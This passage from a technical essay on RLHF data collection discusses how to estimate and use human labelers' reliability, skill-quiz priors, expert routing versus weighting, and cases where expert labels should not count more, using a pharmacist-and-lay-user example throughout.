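*RE-PO* reports larger gains, up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, across four training algorithms and two base models. It also improved results on MultiPref. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use an AI model as the judge, so neither shows whether the answers are more accurate on subjects where experts and lay users disagree. A more direct check would be to see whether the labelers MultiPref lists as experts get higher estimated reliabilities on specialist queries.

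### The trouble with two choices

Estimating reliability is harder when there are only two options, as in most comparisons. Ghiasvand and colleagues found this when they simulated three labelers on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. One labeler was right 90% of the time, and the other two were each right 10% of the time. Their method estimated the good labeler's expertise at 0.28. On the four datasets with more options, its estimates for equally accurate labelers were between 0.81 and 0.99.

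Part of the gap comes from the definition of expertise. With two options, a random guess is right half the time, so a labeler with s = 0.8 is right 90% of the time if the model's predictions are perfect. But an estimate of 0.28 would still put her accuracy at only 64%. The researchers' explanation is that with two options, following the model and guessing at random produce similar labels, so the data contain little information about which a labeler is doing.

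The method still ranked the three labelers correctly, which was enough to train a good model. A mid-sized model reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 67.7% when trained on correct labels and 46.3% with ordinary training. The expertise estimates had to update quickly, however. When they updated more slowly, the model learned the bad labels first, and its accuracy fell to about 42%.

The method found the good labeler even though the other two of the three labelers were right only 10% of the time on two-choice questions. The language model probably already encoded enough information about everyday objects to favour the labeler who was usually right. A reward model built on a strong language model might similarly encode the fact that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin, and give the pharmacist more credit for choosing answer A. But then the developer is using the model's medical information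 to decide which people to trust, after hiring a pharmacist to correct that information.

### When lay users share an error

Suppose a pharmacist and four lay users judge the same 100 queries. All five choose the better answer on 80 of them. The other 20 are hard, and a shared misconception leads all four lay users to choose the wrong answer, while the pharmacist chooses the right one. Her true reliability is 1.00, and theirs is 0.80.

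An EM loop that starts from the majority's choices will treat the lay users as right on all 100 queries, so it will estimate their reliability at 1.00 and the pharmacist's at 0.80, which is exactly backwards. Under these estimates, the majority's choice is certain to be right on every query, so the loop stops. The agreement formula gives the same result. Any two lay users agree on every query, and each of them agrees with the pharmacist on 80%, so the products are 1, 0.6 and 0.6. The square of the pharmacist's u is then 0.36, which makes her reliability 0.80.

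A better starting guess doesn't help. Suppose the loop starts with reliabilities of 0.99 for the pharmacist and 0.80 for the lay users, close to the true values. On a hard query, the pharmacist's vote multiplies the odds in favour of her answer by 99. Each lay user's vote divides them by 4, so four votes divide them by 256. The loop therefore gives the pharmacist only a 28% chance of being right. The next maximisation step lowers her reliability to 0.86 and raises the lay users' to 0.94. After one more round, the loop gives her almost no chance of being right on the hard queries.

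More queries of the same kind would make the loop more confident in the wrong answer, because it assumes that people's errors are independent. If four people were each right 80% of the time, independently, all four would be wrong together on about one query in 600. In this example, that happens on one query in five. Under the independence assumption, the most probable explanation is that the lay users are never wrong.

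Experiments with simulated labelers show the same kind of failure. Hosseini and colleagues ran their method 200 times with one reliable expert and three adversaries, who systematically preferred the worse option. It learned the reversed reward every time. With three reliable experts and one adversary, it learned the correct reward every time. Across every mixture of ten reliable, random and adversarial experts, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversaries, and it failed when adversaries were in the majority. On the hard queries, the lay users' choices in our example look the same as an adversary's, even though the users aren't malicious.

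Those results also depended on the starting point. Hosseini and colleagues normally start with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first update follows the majority. When they started with large random rewards, the method found the correct reward in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one adversary.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested Dawid and Skene's method with one good labeler and two bad ones, all of whom labeled every question. On a set of elementary science questions, a model trained on the method's estimated labels was 19.4% accurate, compared with 43.0% for a majority vote and 56.6% for their own method. They attribute the low accuracy to the unreliable majority, which biased the estimated error rates towards the wrong consensus.

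With a second pharmacist, the developer could tell that some labelers share errors, but not which group is right. Suppose she also judges the 100 queries and agrees with the first pharmacist on all of them. Applying the agreement formula to both pharmacists and one lay user gives reliabilities of 1.00 for the pharmacists and 0.80 for the lay user. Applying it to one pharmacist and two lay users gives 0.80 for the pharmacist and 1.00 for the lay users. If errors were independent, each person's estimated reliability would be the same whichever three people we chose.

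### Using a test score as a prior

A skill test avoids this failure because it doesn't depend on how people vote. For a hard query, the vote weights calculated earlier are 1.38 for the pharmacist and 0.67 for the four lay users combined. The weighted vote therefore favours the pharmacist, with a 67% chance that she is right.

A developer could also combine the test with the EM loop, by treating the test's prediction as if it came from earlier comparisons. If the test predicts a reliability of m, and the developer trusts that prediction as much as n observed comparisons, the maximisation step becomes

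reliability = (n · m + expected number of correct choices) / (n + number of choices).

For the 20 hard queries alone (n = 20), the test predicts reliabilities of 0.80 for the pharmacist and 0.54 for each lay user.

| Round | Chance that the pharmacist is right | Her reliability afterwards | Each lay user's reliability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
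| Final | Over 99% | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The loop now favors the pharmacist's answers and also reveals that the lay users do worse than chance on these queries, which the test alone would not have shown. But it has to start from the test's predictions. If it starts from the majority vote with the same prior, it estimates reliabilities of 0.40 for the pharmacist and 0.77 for the lay users.

It also has to treat hard queries separately. Even with a perfect test, using a single reliability for each person across all 100 queries would fail, just as the loop that started from almost the true reliabilities failed. The developer therefore needs the difficulty ratings as well as the quiz scores.

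The right n depends on how well the quiz predicts reliability. A value of 20 is appropriate if actual reliabilities usually fall within about ten percentage points of the predictions. The small study proposed earlier, which checks quiz scores against gold comparisons, could be used to estimate this spread. If n is too low, a long run of comparisons can outweigh the prior, and if it is too high, the developer learns little from the labels.

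The 99% in the table is much too high, though. The comparisons would look the same if the pharmacist had the misconception and the lay users were right. The test is the only evidence in her favour, and the loop raises its 67% to 99% because it again treats the lay users' errors as independent. If a badly written quiz had caused the lay users' low scores, the loop would give the wrong answer the same high probability.

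Existing methods already have inputs that quiz scores could set. Shejole and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT needs a gold-standard dataset to set its initial reliabilities. A developer could use quiz scores instead. Their own method includes a Gaussian prior on each labeler's β, mainly to keep the calculation stable. Centring that prior on a value predicted from the labeler's quiz score would be a small change.

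### Finding bad labels with a small expert set

Experts can also help by labeling a small set of queries themselves. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a trusted set like this to look for individual bad labels rather than bad labelers. An influence function estimates how the reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

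influence of comparison i = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient of the training loss for that comparison, and g_trusted is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which accounts for how much a change in the model's parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the data. If the influence is positive, the comparison makes the reward model agree less with the experts. A lay user's vote for the confident but wrong answer about statins should have a positive influence if the trusted set contains similar queries that a pharmacist has judged.

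Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impossible for a large language model, so Min and colleagues use an approximation that requires only the gradients. They also compress each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which makes it practical to store the gradients for a large dataset.

They tested the method on real people's comparisons, to which they added simulated bias. In a training set of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. Their trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also concise. In a second test, they flipped 4.2% of the labels to favour flattery and used a trusted set of only 171 comparisons. Influence functions found the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several methods for detecting outliers did.

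They also applied the method to the original data, without flipping any labels. Human reviewers looked at 100 of the comparisons it flagged and judged 47 of them mislabeled. A developer who deleted everything the method flagged would therefore lose about as many good labels as bad ones. Sending the flagged comparisons to an expert would make more sense, because she could then spend her time where a correction is most likely to matter.

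Min and colleagues also simulated an expert and a non-expert, and used influence scores to adjust the non-expert's labeling strategy towards the expert's. That experiment was a proof of concept. A real lay user can't learn pharmacology from a score, but might learn to stop favoring responses for their length.

The trusted set has to include queries that can expose the kind of error the developer wants to find. Short, helpful answers can expose a preference for length, but exposing a misconception about antibiotics takes questions about antibiotics. If a fifth of all queries are hard, as in the example with four lay users, a random set of 171 would include about 34 hard ones, spread over every specialist subject. A developer who is mainly worried about drug interactions should deliberately select queries about them and have more than one pharmacist judge them.

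## Experiments that use known or modelled labeler reliability

A developer who already has estimates of labelers' reliability can use them to adjust how training treats each comparison or to choose which labeler judges each query. Researchers have tried both, although the most detailed experiments use simulated labelers.

### Adjusting the Bradley-Terry model

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan took the first approach in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, the workshop paper that Metz and colleagues' proposal builds on. They tested their adjusted Bradley-Terry model in a setting where labelers were likely to be unreliable. According to the abstract, their models put more weight on characteristics such as factuality than models trained with existing methods did.

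The earlier example of one pharmacist and nine lay users suggests why. Pooling their comparisons produced a reward model with a weight of 0.22 on correctness and 0.77 on length. The lay users were right 70% of the time when the correct answer was longer and 30% when it was shorter, so they are right half the time if both cases are equally common. A developer who knew this would set the lay users' β to zero, and the reward model would learn the pharmacist's weights of 3.8 on correctness and 0.85 on length. Correctness would then count for much more than length, but the bias towards length would remain because the pharmacist shares it.

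A reward model that gives more weight to factuality doesn't necessarily choose the correct answer more often. It could give a large bonus to any answer that cites a drug trial, whether the trial is real or invented. To rule this out, researchers need pairs of answers where they already know which one is correct.

The result also supports modelling reliability in general, and not skill questions in particular, since the abstract mentions no test of the labelers.

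The same abstract lists three alternatives to modelling reliability, and questions how practical and scalable they are:

- **Asking only easy questions.** This avoids bad comparisons about drugs by collecting none. The reward model then has to score drug answers using whatever it learned elsewhere, which may include a preference for length.
- **Giving labelers an AI assistant.** This could help a lay user with the simvastatin query, but only if the assistant gets the interaction right or the user notices that it hasn't.
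- **Relying mainly on AI feedback.** This leaves few human comparisons to weight, but makes the reward model depend on what another AI model gets right.

Comparisons from weak labelers may also be less useful than other kinds of supervision. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable example answers and comparisons, using small language models and people working under time limits. They reached the conclusion stated in the title. Time limits are a convenient way to make real people less reliable, but a rushed pharmacist who misses a sentence makes a different kind of mistake from an unhurried lay user who reads every word and believes the wrong answer.

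### Choosing whom to ask

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues took the second approach in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2026), where "teacher" means a labeler. They point out that three influential RLHF papers assume a single labeler, even though labelers and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

They also cite a proof that no single β can represent a mixed group. In the earlier example, half the comparisons came from pharmacists with β = 1 and half from lay users with β = 0.2. When the reward gap is 2, this group picks the better answer 74% of the time, like one labeler with β = 0.52. When the gap is 4, it does so 84% of the time, like one labeler with β = 0.41. A developer who used either value would misjudge how often the group picks the better answer at the other gap.

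Freedman and colleagues describe two earlier methods for choosing between labelers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) always chose the most rational labeler, the one with the highest β. Barnett and colleagues (2023) chose the labeler whose next answer would most reduce the expected error in the system's estimates. Neither method weighed the value of an answer against its cost.

The newer work adds that trade-off. Its main example is a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. There are three types of paper (application, benchmark and theory), and each of three conferences publishes a different mix of them. The system starts out with no information about how relevant each type is to the student. Every day it does one of two things:

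1. It recommends a conference, and the student reads a random paper from it. The system receives a reward equal to the paper's relevance, but can't observe that reward.
2. It asks one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant. The student reads nothing that day.

The system tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^t · u_t,

where u_t is the reward on day t and γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Asking too few questions leads to bad recommendations, and asking too many wastes days.

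Active teacher selection (ATS) keeps a probability for every possible combination of relevance scores and conference mixes. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the professor would have given that answer if the combination were true. It calculates that chance using the Bradley-Terry formula with the professor's β. It then simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

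The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Suppose application papers and theory papers are equally likely to be the more relevant type, and the gap in relevance is 2 either way. If the third professor prefers application papers, the probability that they are more relevant rises from 50% to almost 100%. If the second professor gives the same answer, it rises to 50.5%, and if the first does, it stays at 50%.

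Freedman and colleagues ran each method 25 times on 20 versions of this problem, for 1,000 steps each time. ATS earned the most reward and estimated the relevance scores most accurately. They also tested a version that could decide when to ask a question but had to ask a randomly chosen professor. It earned less reward and typically failed to identify the best conference.

The experiment shows that choosing the labeler can matter a great deal, but the professors' β values exaggerate how much. Two of the three professors are useless or nearly so, so choosing among them at random wastes about two-thirds of the questions. Real labelers who have passed any screening probably differ much less in reliability.

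The comparison with simpler methods has a similar weakness. Those methods explored for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the relevance scores once, and then kept choosing the conference that looked best. This resembles ordinary RLHF, where developers collect a batch of comparisons before fitting the reward model. But the simpler methods based their estimates on the second professor, who picks the more relevant type only 52% of the time even when the gap is 8. They would have been harder to beat if they had relied on the third professor. Even with the second professor, the two that explored longer picked the best conference about as often as ATS, though they earned less along the way.

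In the main experiment, asking a question used up a day but was otherwise free. In another test, the researchers charged more for asking the better professors and then raised all the prices. ATS asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference, but its overall performance fell only slightly.

The setup doesn't let a professor's expertise vary by topic, which is the part of expertise that matters most for the simvastatin query. Each professor has one β for all types of paper, so nobody can be an expert on theory and a novice on applications. The system can learn to prefer the third professor, but it can't send theory questions to a theorist. It also can't choose the question, because it draws the two types of paper at random.

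### Can a less reliable labeler be more useful?

Freedman and colleagues, following Barnett and colleagues, claim that asking a noisier labeler can be more informative. In the conference example, the best recommendation depends on whether application papers have a relevance of 8 or 6. If they are the more relevant type in both cases, a professor who is never wrong gives the same answer in both. A professor who makes more mistakes when the gap in relevance is small is more informative, because the frequency of those mistakes indicates the size of the gap.

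For example, suppose the gap between two answers is either 1 or 3. A labeler with β = 50 always picks the better answer in both cases. A labeler with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 82% if the gap is 3, so about 20 of this labeler's comparisons would usually be enough to tell whether the gap is 1 or 3.

The second professor in the experiment is much too noisy for this. With β = 0.01, widening the gap from 6 to 8 raises how often he picks the more relevant type by about half a percentage point. Detecting that at two standard errors would take roughly 40,000 answers, but each run had 1,000 steps.

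We can calculate how much noise is ideal. If a labeler's β is known, the information that one comparison gives about the size of the gap is

β² · p(1 − p), where p = σ(β · gap).

This is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely one can estimate a number from data. For a fixed gap, it is highest when the labeler is correct about 92% of the time. The table compares other labelers with that ideal.

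| Labeler's reliability | Information about the size of the gap |
|---|---|
| 60% | 9% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 92% | 100% |
| 95% | 94% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 11% |

A labeler who is right 99.9% of the time tells the developer roughly as little about the size of the gap between two answers as one who is right 60% of the time. The pharmacist, who is right 95% of the time, is close to the ideal. Replacing her with a lay user would make sense only if she almost never made a mistake and the developer cared more about the size of the gap than about which answer is better.

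The argument also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger, which fits mistakes caused by carelessness better than those caused by missing knowledge. If a lay user is wrong equally often no matter how harmful the wrong answer is, his mistakes contain no information about the size of the gap.

### Getting reliability from outside data

ATS requires a β for every labeler before it starts. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate β from a labeler's repeated choices between the same two items when the better item is already known. They use the relation given earlier, in which the log-odds of picking the better item equal β times the gap. The pharmacist picks the better item 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.94, and a lay user picks it 60% of the time, which gives 0.41. Since the gap is the same for both, the pharmacist's β is about seven times the lay user's.

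Using the same pair for everyone puts all the estimates on one scale, but it is awkward with people because a pharmacist who sees the same query 20 times will remember her first answer. A developer would instead need many different gold comparisons with similar gaps, and a way to judge that similarity.

The researchers tested this procedure in a simulation with true β values of 0.01 and 1, rescaling the estimates so that the larger was always 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, which they consider accurate. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish a careful labeler from one who guesses. But that error is 25 times the lower true value, so the result doesn't show that the method can measure a small β.

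Their second application, a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, is closer to using a separate test of skill, because the reliabilities come from published measurements. The "labelers" are medical tests. At each step, the system either gives a patient one of two vaccines or no vaccine, or pays for a test to learn more about which symptoms indicate infection. Symptom surveys cost $1.20, antigen tests $42 and PCR tests $62, and the more expensive tests are more accurate.

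The researchers calculated each test's β from its sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects. They interpreted sensitivity as the probability that the test ranks a healthy patient above an infected one. But sensitivity accounts only for missed infections, so a highly sensitive test can still wrongly flag many healthy people. Similarly, a labeler can catch every dangerous answer by rejecting good ones too.

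ATS identified the better vaccine with few tests. Simpler methods also identified it, but used too many tests. Assigning the three options at random without testing earned slightly more reward than ATS because it had no testing costs, but it did not identify the better vaccine.

This shows that a system can make good use of reliabilities measured elsewhere, but not how to measure them in people. A medical test's sensitivity stays about the same from week to week, but a labeler's reliability depends on the topic, the time of day and whether a chatbot is helping.

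### Weighting compared with routing

Developers can match hard questions to experts, which the system in these experiments can't do. Suppose a developer has 100 queries, of which 20 are hard drug queries and 80 are easy. A pharmacist's comparison costs $4 and a lay user's costs $0.50. These prices are made up, but a large difference is realistic. With $120, the developer can buy one pharmacist comparison for each hard query and one lay comparison for each easy query.

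The developer could assign the queries at random and weight the comparisons afterwards, or route every hard query to a pharmacist and every easy one to a lay user. The reliability formula from earlier gives pharmacists 80% on hard queries and 99% on easy ones, and lay users 54% and 92%. One comparison by a labeler with reliability p gives

1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about which answer is better, so someone who is always right provides one bit and someone who guesses provides none.

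| | Random assignment, then weighting | Routing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard queries judged by a pharmacist | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct choices on hard queries | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| Correct choices on easy queries | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Information about hard queries | 1.2 bits | 5.5 bits |
| Information about easy queries | 52.5 bits | 46.7 bits |
| Cost | $120 | $120 |

Routing provides more than four times as much information about the hard queries for the same money. It provides less about the easy ones, where a pharmacist is slightly better than a lay user, and the total is about the same. But the developer already has plenty of information about easy queries. Weighting makes the 16 hard queries that lay users judged count for little in training the reward model, but it can't supply the judgements that pharmacists would have made.

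Buying more lay comparisons doesn't help much either. The $4 for one pharmacist would pay for eight lay users. If their errors are independent and a coin toss settles ties, their majority is right on a hard query about 59% of the time. On the simvastatin query, extra lay votes make the majority more likely to be wrong.

Routing depends on recognising hard queries before anyone judges them, but the recognition doesn't have to be perfect. If only half the hard queries reach a pharmacist, and the other ten pharmacist comparisons go to easy queries, the expected number of correct choices on hard queries is 13.4, still better than 11.9. Routing beats random assignment on the hard queries whenever the difficulty ratings are better than chance. Weighting needs difficulty ratings too, but developers can revise them after collecting the comparisons, whereas fixing a badly routed query costs money.

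Skill estimates are still useful to developers who route queries. Even if the true reward gaps are equal, a reward model trained with the standard loss would learn a gap of 1.38 from pharmacists who are right on 80% of the hard queries, and 2.39 from lay users who are right on 92% of the easy ones. Including labeler reliability in the training loss can correct the uneven shrinkage described earlier. Having pharmacists also judge some of the easy queries would help put both groups on one scale.

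So routing new comparisons to experts is usually the better way to spend a labeling budget, and reliability estimates can then help developers interpret those comparisons in training. Skill questions can serve either purpose, since a developer has to identify the experts before routing comparisons to them.

### A direct test of skill questions

None of the experiments described here tests real labelers' knowledge, weights their comparisons by their scores, and then measures the resulting reward model. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan study the training step, and Freedman and colleagues use simulated professors in their experiments.

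*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a study of image quality, divides one of its datasets into comparisons from screened and unscreened labelers. The screened labelers had to read numbers hidden in coloured dots and find faint grey shapes on white and black backgrounds, tasks that work like skill questions for eyesight.

The screened labelers also completed training comparisons, so a difference between the groups could come from the training. Labelers either passed or failed the screening and were not given graded weights. A test of seeing faint grey shapes is also probably more closely related to judging image quality than a test of statin knowledge is to noticing an error in a long answer.

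Some of the data needed for a test with language models already exists. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair of answers. They rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave an overall preference. Researchers could use these ratings to check whether experts and crowdworkers differ more on truthfulness than on helpfulness. They could also quiz the labelers, if they can still be reached, although the labelers' knowledge may have changed since they labeled the data.

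A new study would give a clearer answer. Suppose 30 pharmacists and 90 lay users take a supervised 20-question pharmacology quiz. The researchers then randomly divide 3,000 drug queries and 3,000 cover-letter queries among them, so that each person compares responses to 50 queries and no query is used twice. They train six reward models on these 6,000 comparisons, starting from the same language model and changing only how much each comparison counts.

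| Version | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | How well standard training does |
| Graded weights from quiz scores | Whether the proposal improves on that |
| Low scorers dropped on drug queries | Whether graded weights are better than a simple cutoff |
| Weights from job titles | Whether the quiz adds anything to a credential |
| Reliability inferred from the comparisons | Whether a test is necessary |
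| Quiz scores shuffled among the labelers | Whether uneven weights have an effect of their own |

For the fifth version, the researchers could use Shejole and colleagues' method, which fits reliability and rewards together. The shuffled version is a control. If random weights improve the reward model as much as real quiz scores do, then labelers' knowledge didn't cause the improvement.

Dropping low scorers is the most important baseline for graded weights, because it is simple and may work almost as well. In the earlier example with a gap of 2, a lay user's comparison contains about one eleventh as much information about the gap as a pharmacist's. If there are equal numbers of each, dropping the lay users loses only about 8% of the total information. If there are nine lay comparisons for every one from a pharmacist, it loses about 45%, so graded weights can help much more. These figures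 hold only if the lay users make independent errors. If most of them prefer long answers, their comparisons add bias as well as information, and dropping them on drug queries could work better than weighting them.

Researchers who try several cutoffs for dropping labelers and report the one that scores best on the final test will make dropping look better than it is. They should choose both the cutoff and the strength of the graded weights using queries that are not in the final test.

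In the final test, a panel of pharmacists who supplied no training data should decide which answer is better on a new set of drug queries. The correct answer should be the shorter one in half of these pairs, because otherwise a reward model that only measures length could do well. The researchers should also test the models on cover letters to check that giving pharmacists extra weight hasn't made the scores worse there.

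The test set has to be fairly large. If graded weights raise accuracy on drug queries by three percentage points, and the two reward models disagree on 15% of the pairs, the researchers would need about 1,300 test pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At the prices used earlier, having three pharmacists judge each test pair would cost $15,600, almost twice the $8,250 cost of the 6,000 training comparisons.

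More test pairs can't make up for too few labelers. With only 30 pharmacists, two or three unusually good ones could produce most of the improvement. The researchers should repeat the training with different random samples of labelers and check that the ranking of the six versions stays the same.

The researchers could test routing with a further group of labelers by spending another $8,250 on new comparisons, but sending the drug queries to high scorers first. Pharmacists' comparisons, at $4 each, would cost $12,000 for all 3,000 drug queries, so the budget would cover only some of them. If lay users judged 3,000 cover letters for $1,500, the remaining $6,750 would pay for pharmacists to judge 1,687 drug queries, leaving 1,313 without a comparison. Whether this produces a better reward model than weighted comparisons on all 3,000 drug queries depends on how reliable lay users' judgements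 are, which the quiz and the gold comparisons would help to measure.

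## Cases in which experts should not get more weight

Giving a pharmacist's ratings extra weight helps only if one answer is better than the other and her training makes her more likely to recognize which. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to first determine whether disagreement on a given task is noise that hides a true label or a reflection of labelers' own beliefs and experiences.

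### What labelers contribute

According to Coyne, labelers can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority. Labelers who exercise authority help decide how a system should behave because they represent the people it affects, not because they know more than anyone else. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They have to be a random or representative sample, and the developer has to accept their decisions. Coyne also distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or wants.

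| What a label does | Example | Whose labels should count more |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound cheerful or neutral? | People who can predict what the designers would choose |
| Gives evidence about a fact | Can the patient take both drugs? | People who know pharmacology |
| Gives evidence about what people want | Would patients rather hear the warning first? | Nobody, if the labelers are representative |
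| Exercises authority | Should the chatbot take a side in a political dispute? | Nobody, unless fair representation requires it |

Weighting people by a pharmacology quiz is justified only when their answers are used as evidence about facts. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good at detecting what their community thinks, and a pharmacist who talks to patients all day may be one of them, but a quiz on how the body breaks down statins wouldn't measure that skill. Agreement scores and gold comparisons don't suit questions about preferences or authority either, because there is no reason to expect people to agree on them.

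### Correctness and preference in the same click

The right answer to the simvastatin query depends on a fact, so the pharmacist's choice should count for more. But suppose both answers are correct. One tells the patient to ask her doctor about pausing the statin until she finishes the antibiotic, and the other tells her to ask for a different antibiotic. The pharmacist can estimate the risks of each option, but the patient bears them and may mind one more than the other. She may also prefer a gentle warning to a blunt one. The pharmacist's quiz score is irrelevant to those preferences, so it should not give the pharmacist's choice more weight here.

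If each comparison gets a single weight, an expert's preferences about style gain as much weight as their judgment of correctness. Suppose that, when both answers are correct, the pharmacist picks the more technical one 73% of the time and each of nine lay users picks the plainer one 73% of the time. With equal weights, the plainer answer gets 68% of the vote. Counting the pharmacist's comparison nine times gives the correct answer 62.5% of the vote on the simvastatin query, but it also cuts the plainer answer's share to 50% when both are correct, which cancels the lay users' preference for plain language.

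Labelers' knowledge settles only a minority of disagreements in general chat data. Zhang et al. examined samples of comparisons on which labelers disagreed and recorded the causes, often more than one for each comparison. Verbosity was a cause in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers were a cause in 14% and 24%. In 10% of each sample, the answers assumed different levels of expertise in the reader. Giving experts more weight would probably favour answers written for experts. Errors may cause a much larger share of disagreements on medical queries, though, and the figures leave out errors that every labeler overlooked, since these cause no disagreement.

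Experts also disagree with each other. The preprint *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) finds that the two domain experts who judged each MultiPref query disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 queries where both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed, the two pairs chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Giving experts more weight would reverse the crowdworkers' choice in those cases, though the labels don't show which pair was right. The 2,885 queries are probably easier than average, so the overall rate may be higher.

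A developer who uses an AI judge to test expert weighting could underrate the weighting. Jha tested three AI judges, and all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

### Splitting the question

Coyne recommends splitting labeling into separate dimensions and choosing suitable labelers for each. A developer could ask labelers separately which answer is more accurate and which they would rather receive. The pharmacist's comparison would count nine times on accuracy and once on preference. The correct answer would then get 62.5% of the accuracy vote, and the plainer answer would still get 68% of the preference vote.

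*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large set of comparisons for training reward models, provides some support for this. Reward models trained on a mix of pairs that expressed opposite preferences tended to learn spurious patterns such as text format. Stating in advance which preference each pair expressed helped to avoid this.

The developer still has to combine the two results. The votes in the example correspond to score gaps of 0.51 for accuracy and 0.78 for plain language. If the developer simply adds the scores, a wrong but plain answer beats a correct but technical one by 0.27. To prevent this, accuracy has to count more than 1.5 times as much as plain language. Coyne leaves open how to settle such conflicts. For drug safety, the developer could avoid the trade-off by first rejecting inaccurate answers, then ranking the rest by how plain their language is.

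Labelers may not keep the two questions apart either. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone affects how often people notice errors, so a lay user's accuracy votes will probably partly reflect style. The low weight on those votes limits the damage. Some wording also involves both questions. Calling muscle damage "rare" is both a claim about how often it happens and a choice about how much to alarm the patient.

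### Labels without a stable preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often don't have a preference, though asking them what they prefer assumes that they do. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, one labeler rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

The researchers classified 44 cases in which a labeler gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but have to give one, and another 14 to be constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever strikes them first. These shares describe only cases that were already inconsistent. Ratings out of 100 also leave more room to vary than a choice between two answers, and the researchers accept that people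 probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

They suggest giving more weight to labelers who answer consistently:

loss = Σ_j consistency_j · L_j,

where L_j is the loss from labeler j's comparisons. The consistency score reflects how often a labeler makes the same choice when a query comes up again, possibly with new wording or with the answers in the opposite order. This is loss weighting with a different source for the weights. Repeating 5% of the queries would add about 5% to the labeling cost, but each person needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether these weights improve a reward model.

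Consistency and knowledge can give opposite weights:

| Labeler | Question | Weight from quiz score | Weight from consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Do the drugs interact? | High | High |
| Lay user with a firm misconception | Do the drugs interact? | Low | High |
| Lay user who guesses | Do the drugs interact? | Low | Low |
| Pharmacist with no settled view | Which tone is better? | High | Low |
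| Patient who always wants plain language | Which tone is better? | Low | High |

Measuring consistency can't reveal a labeler's firm misconception, because she will give the same wrong answer each time. But weighting by quiz scores gives a pharmacist with no settled view on tone more weight than a patient who knows what tone she wants. A developer who asks about accuracy and preference separately could weight the accuracy ratings by quiz score and the preference ratings by consistency.

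Weighting labelers by consistency can still shift the result in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the labelers gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. When the researchers drew five labelers at a time, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority's verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

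They measured consistency there by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. A pharmacist who recognises that one question about painkillers is dangerous and another is harmless would look less consistent than a lay user who rates both at 80. Repeated queries don't have this problem, so they are a better basis for weights.

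### Whose views the weights represent

Education barely predicted consistency in PluriHarms. Scores on a knowledge test are more likely than consistency to depend on schooling and on the language of the test. Suppose 100 native English speakers and 100 non-native speakers take a pharmacology quiz in English. Forty of the native speakers and 20 of the non-native speakers score as well as the pharmacist, and everyone else scores like the lay user. On a hard query, where a high scorer counts 8.3 times as much as a low scorer, the non-native speakers' share of the total weight falls from 50% to 39%.

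If the scores reflect knowledge of drugs, giving high scorers more weight is reasonable when the question is whether two drugs interact. But using the same weights for tone, acceptable risk or politics takes influence away from non-native speakers who score lower, even though they know as much about these matters as anyone.

The scores may also be wrong. Americans call a common painkiller acetaminophen, while the British call it paracetamol, so a quiz whose questions use only one name could underrate a pharmacist because of where she trained. Exam designers use differential item functioning analysis to look for such questions. It compares how people from different groups with the same overall ability answer each question. If pharmacists from one country keep missing a question that equally able ones elsewhere get right, the wording may be at fault. But the analysis can't reveal a bias that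 affects every question equally, such as difficult English throughout. Offering the quiz in several languages would help more.

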